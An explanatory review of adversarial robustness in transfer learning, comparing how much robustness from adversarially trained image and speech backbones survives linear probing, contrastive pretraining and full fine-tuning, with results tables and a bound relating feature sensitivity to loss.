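# How much adversarial robustness survives linear probing and full fine-tuning

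## Background: robust backbones and the ways to adapt them

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right answer even when someone has slightly altered the input to cause a mistake. Transfer learning means training a neural network on one large task and reusing it on a second, usually smaller one. The two are often combined because making a network robust takes a lot of computation. People do it once, on a big general dataset, and then retrain some or all of the network on the images they care about, which are usually ordinary images with no attacks in them. How robust the new classifier is depends a good deal on which weights the retraining changes.

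### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An image classifier turns an array of pixel values into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels an image x as y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ, very close to x, that the classifier assigns to another class. "Very close" means that the size of δ is at most a perturbation budget ε. Most studies measure size by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and write the budget in 255ths because image files usually store values from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, which a person will rarely notice. Some studies use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ, and budgets under the two norms are not directly comparable.

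Ordinarily trained networks have essentially no resistance to adversarial attacks. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network correctly labelled 95.01% of unperturbed test images (its clean accuracy) but 0.00% after an attack at 8/255 (its robust accuracy). A network trained to resist such attacks had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy.

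### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard way to produce the second kind of network is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, D is the distribution of images and labels, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer attacks the current network on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the attacked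 images, and takes an ordinary training step.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, because each of its steps requires a forward and backward pass through the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) estimates that training with a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as normal training. This makes it appealing to train a robust model once, typically on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and reuse it.

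### How PGD and AutoAttack measure robust accuracy

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a measured robust accuracy always refers to some particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

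The gradient gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. The attack moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and the projection Π then moves the image back inside the budget if it is outside. PGD-20 means twenty such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size ε.

PGD can fail without any sign that it has, making a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Against one CIFAR-10 network they tested, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes but the same loss left 79.67% robust accuracy, while their full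 test, AutoAttack, left 40.22%.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are PGD variants that adjust their own step size. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which the network's confidence does not affect. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, and lower by more than ten percentage points for 13. The drop was often modest for adversarially trained networks. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum standard.

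Transfer studies often report robustness against PGD alone. PGD could stall on a network that has trained on clean images until its predictions are highly confident, so these studies' figures for surviving robustness are best read as upper limits.

### Backbone and head

A notation from Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, makes the ways of adapting a network easy to tell apart. They write the classifier as

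f(x) = W g(x).

The backbone g is every layer before the last. It turns an image into r numbers, called features. The linear head W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and a class's score is the sum of the features weighted by its row. In a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with roughly 25 million parameters, r is 2,048, so a head for 100 classes has about 205,000 weights, under 1% of the total.

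A robust backbone is the g that remains after removing the head from an adversarially trained model. The new task has different classes, so every adaptation method must train a new head W. The methods differ in whether and how they change g.

| Method | Backbone g | Head W |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Every weight stays fixed | Trains |
| Partial fine-tuning | Some layers train, the others stay fixed | Trains |
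| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Mostly fixed; a small set of existing or added parameters trains | Trains |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight trains | Trains, usually from random values |
| LP-FT | Fixed in the first stage, trains in the second | Trains in both stages |

Partial fine-tuning covers a whole range. Shafahi and colleagues divided one network into 17 blocks and retrained the last one, then the last two, and so on until nothing stayed frozen. (They reset the chosen blocks to random values first, which is harsher than the usual practice of continuing from the pretrained weights.)

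*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared four parameter-efficient methods besides linear probing. One updates only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Adapters insert small trainable modules into every layer. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices. Visual prompt tuning feeds a few extra learnable vectors into each attention layer of a vision transformer. The last three keep the original backbone weights fixed but still change the features, because the added parts change what the backbone computes. Only linear probing leaves the function g unchanged.

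LP-FT is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning that starts from the probed head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave the main argument for it in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. In ordinary full fine-tuning, the head starts out random and makes large errors, so gradient descent changes the backbone to suit a head that is still poor. The features change for inputs like the training data and much less for others, an effect they call feature distortion. Starting from a good head leaves less error to correct, so the backbone changes less. They tested natural shifts in the data, such as a move from photographs to sketches. Averaged over ten such shifts, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on data like the training data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data. They did not test adversarial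 attacks, so whether feature distortion also explains a loss of adversarial robustness has to be tested separately.

### Inherited robustness and robustness gained on the new task

An adapted classifier can get its robustness from the backbone or from the adaptation itself. If adaptation uses only clean images, the training objective has no inner maximum, so nothing in it rewards resistance to attack. Any robust accuracy beyond that of an ordinary network must then be inherited robustness, meaning that it comes from the backbone. The natural control is a standard backbone put through the same procedure. When Shafahi and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 head on an ordinary ImageNet network, it reached 90.49% clean accuracy and 0.01% robust accuracy at 5/255.

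The alternative is adversarial training on the new task. This solves the min-max problem again, but minimizes only over the weights that the method trains. It can create robustness from scratch. Hua and colleagues took Swin, a vision transformer with standard ImageNet pretraining, and adversarially fine-tuned all of its weights on CIFAR-10. It reached 51.79% robust accuracy against PGD-10 at 8/255. The same procedure reached 59.12% from a robust backbone, so robust pretraining added about 7 points, far less than the 59.12% alone might suggest. Creating robustness this way does require training the backbone. When the standard backbone was frozen and only the head was adversarially trained, robust accuracy was 1.62%.

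Much recent work is about robustness gained in this second way. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 40 backbones on six datasets, always with an adversarial loss on the new task, and found full fine-tuning the best protocol overall. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) tested whether the faster, one-step FGSM could replace PGD during adversarial fine-tuning. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, full fine-tuning with FGSM came within a percentage point of PGD's best robust accuracy at budgets of 2, 4 and 8. Neither result directly measures how much inherited robustness survives, because that requires training on clean images from the new task. The *Guide*'s result is therefore compatible with the finding that, on clean data, linear probing often keeps robustness that full fine-tuning loses.

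### What a frozen backbone costs in clean accuracy

If linear probing were as accurate as full fine-tuning, the choice would be easy. On some tasks it comes close and on others it is hopeless. In 2020 Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted robust and standard ImageNet networks to twelve classification tasks, once with fixed features and a new linear head and once with the full network free to train. Three of the tasks show the spread in clean accuracy:

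| New task | Robust, fixed features | Robust, full network | Standard, fixed features | Standard, full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.14% | 86.24% | 38.69% | 86.57% |
| Cars | 50.67% | 91.48% | 44.63% | 91.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.53% | 98.68% | 81.31% | 97.63% |

Freezing the robust backbone lowers accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 42 on Aircraft. The resulting Aircraft classifier is wrong more than half the time even without an attack, which is too often to be useful. Standard networks lose even more when frozen, so robust pretraining does not explain the drop. A likelier reason is that Aircraft and Cars require telling apart similar aircraft or car models, which is hard for a linear layer using features learned for ImageNet's broader classes.

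These are clean accuracies, so they don't measure how much robustness survives. Each entry is also the best result over several architectures and training budgets, so the fixed and full figures in a row need not come from the same backbone. Salman and colleagues found that the best training budget for most of the tasks, including Aircraft and Cars, was about a tenth of the best one for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some of the best-performing robust backbones had therefore been trained against very small perturbations and may have had little robustness to transfer.

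### The robust-to-clean ratio

Gaps in clean accuracy of this size make robust accuracy hard to compare. A frozen-backbone Aircraft classifier with 44% clean accuracy cannot exceed 44% robust accuracy even if every attack on it fails. Low robust accuracy may mean that attacks succeed, or just that the classifier had low clean accuracy.

Comparing with the source task does not fix this. Shafahi and colleagues had a robust ImageNet network with 59.05% clean accuracy and roughly 27% robust accuracy at 5/255. With a new head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, it scored 88.33% clean and 22.66% robust. About five-sixths of the robust accuracy seems to have survived, which is roughly how they describe it. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand, so the two scores are hard to compare. The network classifies far more images correctly on CIFAR-10 before the attack, and the attack removes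 a larger share of those correct answers than it did on ImageNet.

The robust-to-clean ratio captures that share. It is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy for the same adapted model:

$$\text{robust-to-clean ratio} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

A model that classifies an image correctly under attack also classifies it correctly without the attack, so the ratio of robust to clean accuracy is the fraction of correct answers that survive the attack. This ratio is about 0.46 for the ImageNet network on its original task and about 0.26 after transfer to CIFAR-10. By this measure, a little over half of the robustness survived the transfer.

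A ratio of 1 is an unrealistic target. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 87.25% clean and 45.84% robust accuracy has a ratio of 0.53, even on the task it was trained for. Ratios are comparable only for the same attack and budget, since a weaker attack raises them all. They also need to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a classifier that gives every image the same label never changes its answer under attack. Its ratio is exactly 1, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

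## Measurements with a frozen backbone and a new head

The most direct way to measure inherited robustness is to train a linear probe on a robust backbone, using clean images from the new task, and then attack the resulting model. The backbone stays frozen, so any loss of robustness must come from the new images or from how the new head weighs the features. A comparison with full fine-tuning also requires training a copy of the same network with every weight free and measuring how much robustness it loses.

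### Transfers from CIFAR and ImageNet backbones

In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment for six pairs of source and target task. Their CIFAR backbones were wide residual networks adversarially trained at 8/255. Their ImageNet backbone was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 5/255, and they enlarged the CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels to fit it. For two of the pairs, they randomly split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50, trained a backbone on one set, and fitted a new head to each set. Every robust backbone had an ordinarily trained counterpart as a control.

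The table shows clean accuracy, then PGD-20 accuracy, both in percent. The last two columns show the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, first for the new classifier and then for the robust source network on its own task.

| Source → new task | ε | Standard backbone | Robust backbone | New ratio | Source's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 / 0.00 | 72.05 / 17.70 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
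| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | 8/255 | 71.44 / 0.00 | 58.48 / 15.86 | 0.27 | not reported |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → same half | 8/255 | 80.20 / 0.00 | 64.96 / 25.16 | 0.39 | not reported |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

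Robust backbones always gave the new classifier some robustness, while standard backbones gave it essentially none. Where the source's ratio is known, the new classifier kept between 48% (ImageNet to CIFAR-100) and 65% (CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10) of it.

Those percentages depend partly on how hard the two tasks are. Ten classes are easier to defend than a hundred, so moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 should raise the ratio if nothing else changes. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from the start has a ratio of 0.53, more than twice the transferred classifier's 0.25. When the transfer is from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the classifier's ratio is about three-quarters of what adversarial training on CIFAR-100 gives.

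The split of CIFAR-100 avoids most of this problem because both halves have 50 classes and the same kind of image. When the new head was trained on the same classes as the backbone, the ratio was 0.39, about the same as the 0.38 of a robust network on all of CIFAR-100, so training a head on clean images seems to reduce robustness only slightly by itself. On the 50 unfamiliar classes, the ratio fell to 0.27. The features are less robust to perturbation when the head uses them to distinguish classes that were absent from adversarial training.

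Shafahi and colleagues averaged the results for the two halves, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy. They compared this with a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes, which reached 59.87% and 22.76%, and concluded that transfer matched adversarial training in accuracy. The comparison favors transfer, since each of the two heads classified images into only 50 classes.

The transferred classifiers are much less robust than a network trained adversarially on the target task. A ResNet-50 trained adversarially on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images reached 82.00% clean and 53.11% robust accuracy at 5/255, so the clean-trained head on ImageNet features was 6 points more accurate without an attack and 30 points less accurate with one. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gaps were 9 and 14 points. With very few CIFAR-100 training images per class, however, the frozen backbone had higher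 clean and robust accuracy than both adversarial training from scratch and adversarial fine-tuning of the same robust ImageNet network, and it needed about a third of the compute used for fine-tuning.

Vulnerability on the source task also helps to predict vulnerability after linear probing in backbones that were not adversarially trained. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared backbones pretrained on ImageNet by different methods, with and without labels, and found a strong correlation between the two vulnerabilities. For one backbone, MoCo v3, attacks on individual images cut performance by 54% on ImageNet and by 56% after linear probing on other tasks.

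### Why deeper heads looked more robust

A linear head on the robust ImageNet features fitted only 88.84% of the CIFAR-100 training images, so Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with a network of up to five hidden layers, each with 2,048 units. One hidden layer was enough to fit every training image. The hidden layers did not improve accuracy on new images, but PGD-20 accuracy rose as the researchers added more of them.

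The same thing happened with the standard backbone:

| Hidden layers in the head | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 accuracy, standard backbone | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.31% | 6.61% |

A standard backbone has no robustness to pass on, so PGD was probably stalling, as it can on very confident networks. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability that the network computes from the scores, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient with respect to the scores is

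$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y].$$

A head that fits its training data perfectly tends to give the correct class a probability very close to 1, so every term of this gradient is close to zero and can round to exactly zero in ordinary computer arithmetic.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) objective avoids the problem by working on the scores directly. In its simplest form the attacker maximizes

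$$\max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y,$$

the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one. The gradient is +1 for one score and −1 for the other, however confident the network is. When Shafahi and colleagues ran a 20-step attack with this objective, the standard backbone's apparent robustness disappeared completely, to 0.00%. With the robust backbone, robustness held under CW as the head got deeper. So the backbone supplied real robustness, and the extra that seemed to come from deeper heads was at least partly a failure of PGD.

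Neither PGD nor CW was the stronger attack in both settings. With linear heads over ImageNet features, PGD was stronger on CIFAR-10, leaving 22.66% accuracy against 26.01% for CW. On the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, CW was stronger, leaving 9.68% against 11.63% for PGD. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness in each case. The standard backbone also provides an easy check on the attack, because any robustness it appears to have is probably an error.

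Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise. Yagoda and colleagues reported in 2025 that a head on frozen diffusion features was only slightly less robust than adversarially trained networks. Their method draws random noise whenever it classifies an image, which can make gradient attacks less effective. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) held the noise constant while attacking a linear probe for CIFAR-10, and found that diffusion features still need robust training to be competitive.

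### Clean heads on contrastive backbones

Contrastive learning trains a backbone without labels. It makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give them similar features while keeping the features of different images apart. Adversarial contrastive learning adds perturbations that push the features of matching images apart, and trains the network to keep them similar anyway. The backbone is therefore trained to resist attacks on its features, but not attacks on class predictions. Adding a linear head trained on clean images tests whether robustness carries over to a new kind of task, even when the images are the same.

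Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 in this way on CIFAR-10. Their method, ACL, compares clean pairs and attacked pairs at the same time. Both streams share the convolutional weights, but each has its own batch normalization, the layers that rescale activations to a standard range. After pretraining, one can run the backbone with either set of normalization parameters. They froze everything and trained heads on clean or on attacked images, with these clean and robust accuracies:

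| Head trained on | Normalization from clean images | Normalization from attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.02% / 0.20% | 79.76% / 30.31% |
| Attacked images | 82.63% / 0.28% | 74.22% / 44.22% |

The backbones in the two columns have identical convolutional weights, but only one is robust. Changing the normalization parameters, a tiny fraction of the network, was enough to remove nearly all the robustness. Common training software keeps updating normalization statistics by default even when the weights are frozen, so a "frozen" backbone can change by accident.

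The rows differ only in the head. With the robust normalization, an adversarially trained head had 14 points more robust accuracy than a clean head on the same features, and about 5 points less clean accuracy. A clean head does not necessarily rely on the most stable features available, so a low robust accuracy after linear probing can come from a fragile backbone or from a head that relies on less stable features. But adversarially training the head cannot make up for a backbone without robust features. With the other normalization, the adversarially trained head reached only 0.28% robust accuracy, and *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) reports 0% for an adversarially trained linear head on a standard CIFAR-100 backbone.

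Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the clean head as their main test in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* They compared five ways of pretraining a ResNet-18, including their own, AdvCL. RoCL is another adversarial contrastive method, while AP-DPE pretrains on puzzles such as reassembling a scrambled image. For the results below, pretraining and head training both used CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

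| Pretraining | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with labels | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% | 0.53 |
| AP-DPE | 78.30% | 18.22% | 16.07% | 0.21 |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% | 0.36 |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 0.50 |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 0.53 |

Clean accuracies are within 3 points of each other, while robust accuracies under AutoAttack range from 16% to 43%. The method used to make a backbone robust evidently has a large effect on how much robustness remains with a head trained on clean data.

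AdvCL differs from earlier contrastive methods in two main ways. It attacks the original image instead of a heavily cropped and recoloured version, because an attacker would later face the original. It also groups the training images into clusters and trains the network to predict each image's cluster under attack, a task similar to classification. The first change appears to matter more. In one comparison it raised PGD accuracy from 43.51% to 50.19%, while removing the cluster labels from the full method lowered it only from 50.45% to 48.89%.

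Under PGD, AdvCL's robust accuracy is 6 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training with labels, but under AutoAttack it is only about a third of a point higher. RoCL's robust accuracy is 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

Fan and colleagues also transferred the CIFAR-10 backbones to STL-10, a ten-class dataset that shares nine of its classes with CIFAR-10. The backbone with label-based adversarial training had 54.70% clean accuracy, 30.45% under PGD and 22.26% under AutoAttack. Its ratio of AutoAttack accuracy to clean accuracy fell from 0.53 on CIFAR-10 to 0.41 on STL-10, a smaller drop than in most of the 2019 transfers, perhaps because the classes are so similar. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack grew from 2 points to 8. The 2019 study didn't test its transfers with AutoAttack. If the gap is similar for them, their PGD-20 figures are noticeably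 too high.

Jiang and colleagues measured 30.31% robust accuracy for a clean head on their own ACL backbone, while Fan and colleagues measured 42.87% for the same method. The two groups probably trained their heads differently, which would fit the 14-point effect of the head in the earlier experiment. A weaker attack can't explain the gap, because Fan and colleagues still measured 39.13% under AutoAttack. Small differences between studies of linear probing shouldn't carry much weight.

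Neither group trained every weight on clean images. Fan and colleagues omitted this experiment because they took earlier work to have established that it could not preserve robustness. They did train every weight adversarially, which almost erased the differences between backbones. AP-DPE's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 16.07% to 48.13%, ahead of the backbone with label-based adversarial training at 46.19%. Addepalli and colleagues preferred frozen backbones for a related reason: adversarial fine-tuning changes the network so much that the result may depend more on training settings than on the backbone. These choices make sense for ranking pretraining methods, but they leave much of this literature with careful measurements of heads trained on clean images and no clean full fine-tuning results to compare them with.

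### A robust encoder that lost almost everything

Freezing a backbone does not guarantee that robustness survives. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) started from DINO, a vision transformer that Meta trained on ImageNet without labels. They made it robust with DeACL, which fine-tunes an encoder so that attacked images keep nearly the same features as clean ones. Then they froze the backbone and trained linear heads on clean images from three datasets.

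They ran two 20-step attacks on each classifier, both with perturbations of up to 8/255. One moved the backbone's features as far as possible without using the head. The other was ordinary PGD on the classification loss.

| New task | Clean | Attack on the features | PGD on the task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

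Running only the feature attack would have given a robust-to-clean ratio of 0.80 for CIFAR-10, when the real figure is at most 0.02. That attack maximizes how far the features move, which may be in a direction that the head barely uses. PGD instead searches for a change in the features that flips the label, and a small change can be enough.

The results were no better when the linear layer was used for tasks other than classifying whole images. When it labelled every pixel of street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset, the standard score for overlap with the correct regions was 0.36 without an attack, 0.31 under the attack on the features and 0.03 under a task-specific attack. When it estimated depth, the robust encoder's error under a task-specific attack was 1.71, hardly better than the standard encoder's 1.79.

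Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to a mismatch between datasets. They had used ImageNet to make the encoder robust, and STL-10, the only task on which much robustness survived, consists of ImageNet pictures. The results of Addepalli and colleagues fit this explanation. They applied the same kind of method to a wide residual network, but used CIFAR-100 for both pretraining and the new task. A clean linear head then reached 50.71% clean accuracy and 24.63% robust accuracy under GAMA, an attack that was stronger than PGD-20 on their reference network. A supervised network with adversarial training reached 25.89% under the same attack. The architectures also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset mismatch.

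Work on world models, networks that predict how an environment will change, gives the idea some further support. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) reports that it was important to adversarially fine-tune an image encoder on data from the task itself rather than on a generic dataset such as ImageNet.

The 2% is harder to reconcile with the 22.66% that Shafahi and colleagues found for ImageNet features on CIFAR-10, where the datasets were also mismatched. They used a smaller perturbation budget, 5/255. Their backbone was also adversarially trained to classify perturbed images correctly, while the DINO encoder was trained only to keep its features stable under perturbation. Either difference could explain much of the gap, and no experiment here separates their effects.

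### Speech models with frozen backbones

The best recent evidence from outside image classification concerns speech. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) studies Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM, three large networks that learn general features from audio. People usually freeze such a network and train a small classifier on a weighted mixture of all its layers. The head in this study therefore learns the mixture too, which makes it slightly more than a linear probe, but the backbone's weights do not change.

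They made each backbone robust before choosing a task, using 100 hours of unlabelled speech. During this training, they attacked each recording to disturb the network's layers, then adjusted the weights to reduce the disturbance, with most emphasis on the layer it affected most. A second term in the loss kept the features of clean speech close to their original values. They then froze the backbone and trained the layer mixture and the classifier on clean recordings.

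The perturbation budget was 30 decibels below the signal, meaning that the Euclidean norm of the added noise could be at most about 3.2% of the recording's. They ran four attacks, including two designed for this defence, and counted a recording as robust only if it survived all of them. These are the clean and robust accuracies for Wav2Vec2, in percent:

| Task | Standard backbone, frozen | Robust backbone, frozen | Ratio for robust backbone | Adversarial training of every weight |
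|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 95.2 / 5.5 | 93.7 / 62.2 | 0.66 | 91.0 / 82.9 |
| Intent classification | 94.1 / 2.7 | 92.8 / 61.0 | 0.66 | 90.8 / 77.5 |
| Speaker identification | 87.6 / 0.5 | 84.4 / 34.8 | 0.41 | 82.1 / 53.0 |
| Emotion recognition | 67.5 / 0.8 | 65.2 / 26.5 | 0.41 | 62.6 / 38.7 |

Averaged across all three backbones and four tasks, the robust backbone raised robust accuracy by 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The ratios ranged from 0.41 to 0.73. They can't be compared with the image results, because a 30-decibel budget on audio has no equivalent in pixel values. But the comparison with the standard backbone is strong, because only the backbone differed, while the head, the clean training data and the attacks were the same.

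Robustness after adaptation depended on which layers had been stabilized. When Mousavi and colleagues stabilized only the last layer, robust accuracy after clean adaptation was 21.7 points lower on average, because the earlier layers stayed vulnerable and the new classifier could use them. The features also had to stay informative. Without the term that preserves clean features, the features of Wav2Vec2 moved less under attack than in any other version, partly because they had become less informative. Clean accuracy fell by almost 19 points and robust accuracy by 30 compared with the full method.

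As with the contrastive backbones, a better head recovered some robustness. Retraining only the head to put more distance between clean recordings and the decision boundary added 4.0 points on average, without any adversarial examples from the new task. Adversarial training of the head added another 2.7 points.

The last column of the table is the only case in which the study trained the whole network on the task, and it used attacked recordings to do so. The column shows how robust a model can be after 10.7 GPU-hours of this training for each new task, but not how clean full fine-tuning would affect the robust backbones.

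### The Leiden thesis and its 66%

*Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, reports that about 66% of robustness survived transfer. For each test image that a classifier gets right, Wünsch searched for the smallest perturbation with which a 40-step PGD attack could change the label, and took the median over the images. The 66% is the new classifier's median as a share of the source network's. It is not a share of robust accuracy, which measures how many images are still classified correctly when attacked with perturbations of a fixed size.

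The figure also sometimes comes from retraining more than the last layer. The main example is a seven-layer network that moved from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to EMNIST, which adds letters. The source median was 0.405 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The best transferred median, 0.270 (two-thirds of the source median), came from retraining five of the seven layers. Retraining only the last layer gave 0.195 (48%).

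Other networks varied widely in how much robustness they kept when only the last layer was replaced and trained on EMNIST. A four-layer convolutional network kept 62% of its source median and had 84.0% clean accuracy, close to the 84.6% from adversarial training on EMNIST. A smaller one kept 10%, which left it no more robust than an ordinarily trained EMNIST network.

The measure is unreliable for the transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. A wide residual network with a new last layer kept its entire source median of 0.028, which looks like a perfect transfer, but its clean accuracy was 10.5%. The median covers only the images that the classifier got right, and those were probably the easiest in the set. Wünsch mentions this possible bias and says there was no time to tune the training settings. The settings may well explain the low accuracy, since Shafahi and colleagues reached 41.59% on the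 same pair of datasets with a similar architecture. The four-layer EMNIST result is more informative because that classifier was still accurate enough to use.

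## Theory: what a linear head can inherit

Some robust backbones keep much of their robustness under a new linear head, and others lose nearly all of it. In 2022 Nern and colleagues proved two theorems that help explain the difference. Both are based on how far an attacker can move the backbone's features. The first limits how much an attack can raise the loss. The second gives a condition under which no attack within the budget can change the predicted label of a particular image. Both theorems hold regardless of how the backbone and head were trained.

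### The adversarial sensitivity score

A perturbation δ moves the features of an image x from g(x) to g(x + δ). The adversarial sensitivity score S is the length of the largest such shift, averaged over n images:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\;\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

The budget ε can be measured in any norm, but the feature shift is always measured in Euclidean distance. The formula contains no labels and no head, so anyone with a backbone and some images from a new task can estimate S before training anything.

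Nern and colleagues estimated the maximum by using 20 steps of PGD to increase the distance between clean and attacked features. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so their scores may be too low.

The score also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every head weight by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes S ten times larger. Scores can therefore be compared across images for one backbone at one budget, but S alone can't be used to rank different backbones.

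### How the features limit the rise in loss

Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss on an image x with label y, and let W_k be the row of head weights for class k. The head norm H is the length of the longest row, max_k ‖W_k‖₂. For any fixed set of n images, the finite-sample version of the first theorem is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\right]\;\le\; C\,H\,S.$$

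The left side is the loss gap, the average rise in loss under the worst attack. C is the loss's Lipschitz constant, so if no class score changes by more than some amount, the loss changes by at most C times that amount.

For cross-entropy, C is 2, because the absolute values of the gradient's terms, p_k − 1[k = y], add up to 2(1 − p_y), which is at most 2.

The proof follows one image at a time. Let δ_i be the perturbation that raises the loss on image i the most, and let v_i = g(x_i + δ_i) − g(x_i) be the shift that it causes in the features. Because f = Wg, the score of class k changes by W_k v_i, and the definition of C gives

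$$\ell(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\;\le\; C\,\max_k |W_k v_i|.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |W_k v_i| ≤ ‖W_k‖₂ ‖v_i‖₂ ≤ H ‖v_i‖₂. The perturbation that increases the loss most is within the budget, so ‖v_i‖₂ is at most the largest feature shift possible for that image. Averaging over the images completes the proof, because S is the average of these largest shifts.

The full theorem concerns the expected loss over every image that the task could produce, so it adds a term for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of the n images,

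$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal{L}\;\le\; C\,H\,S + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

Here 𝓛 is the expected loss on clean images, 𝓛_adv is the expected loss under the worst attack, and B is an upper limit on the loss for any one image. The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to be from its expectation. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, the term is about 0.014B. The inequality applies to a classifier fixed in advance, so the head must not have been trained on the n images.

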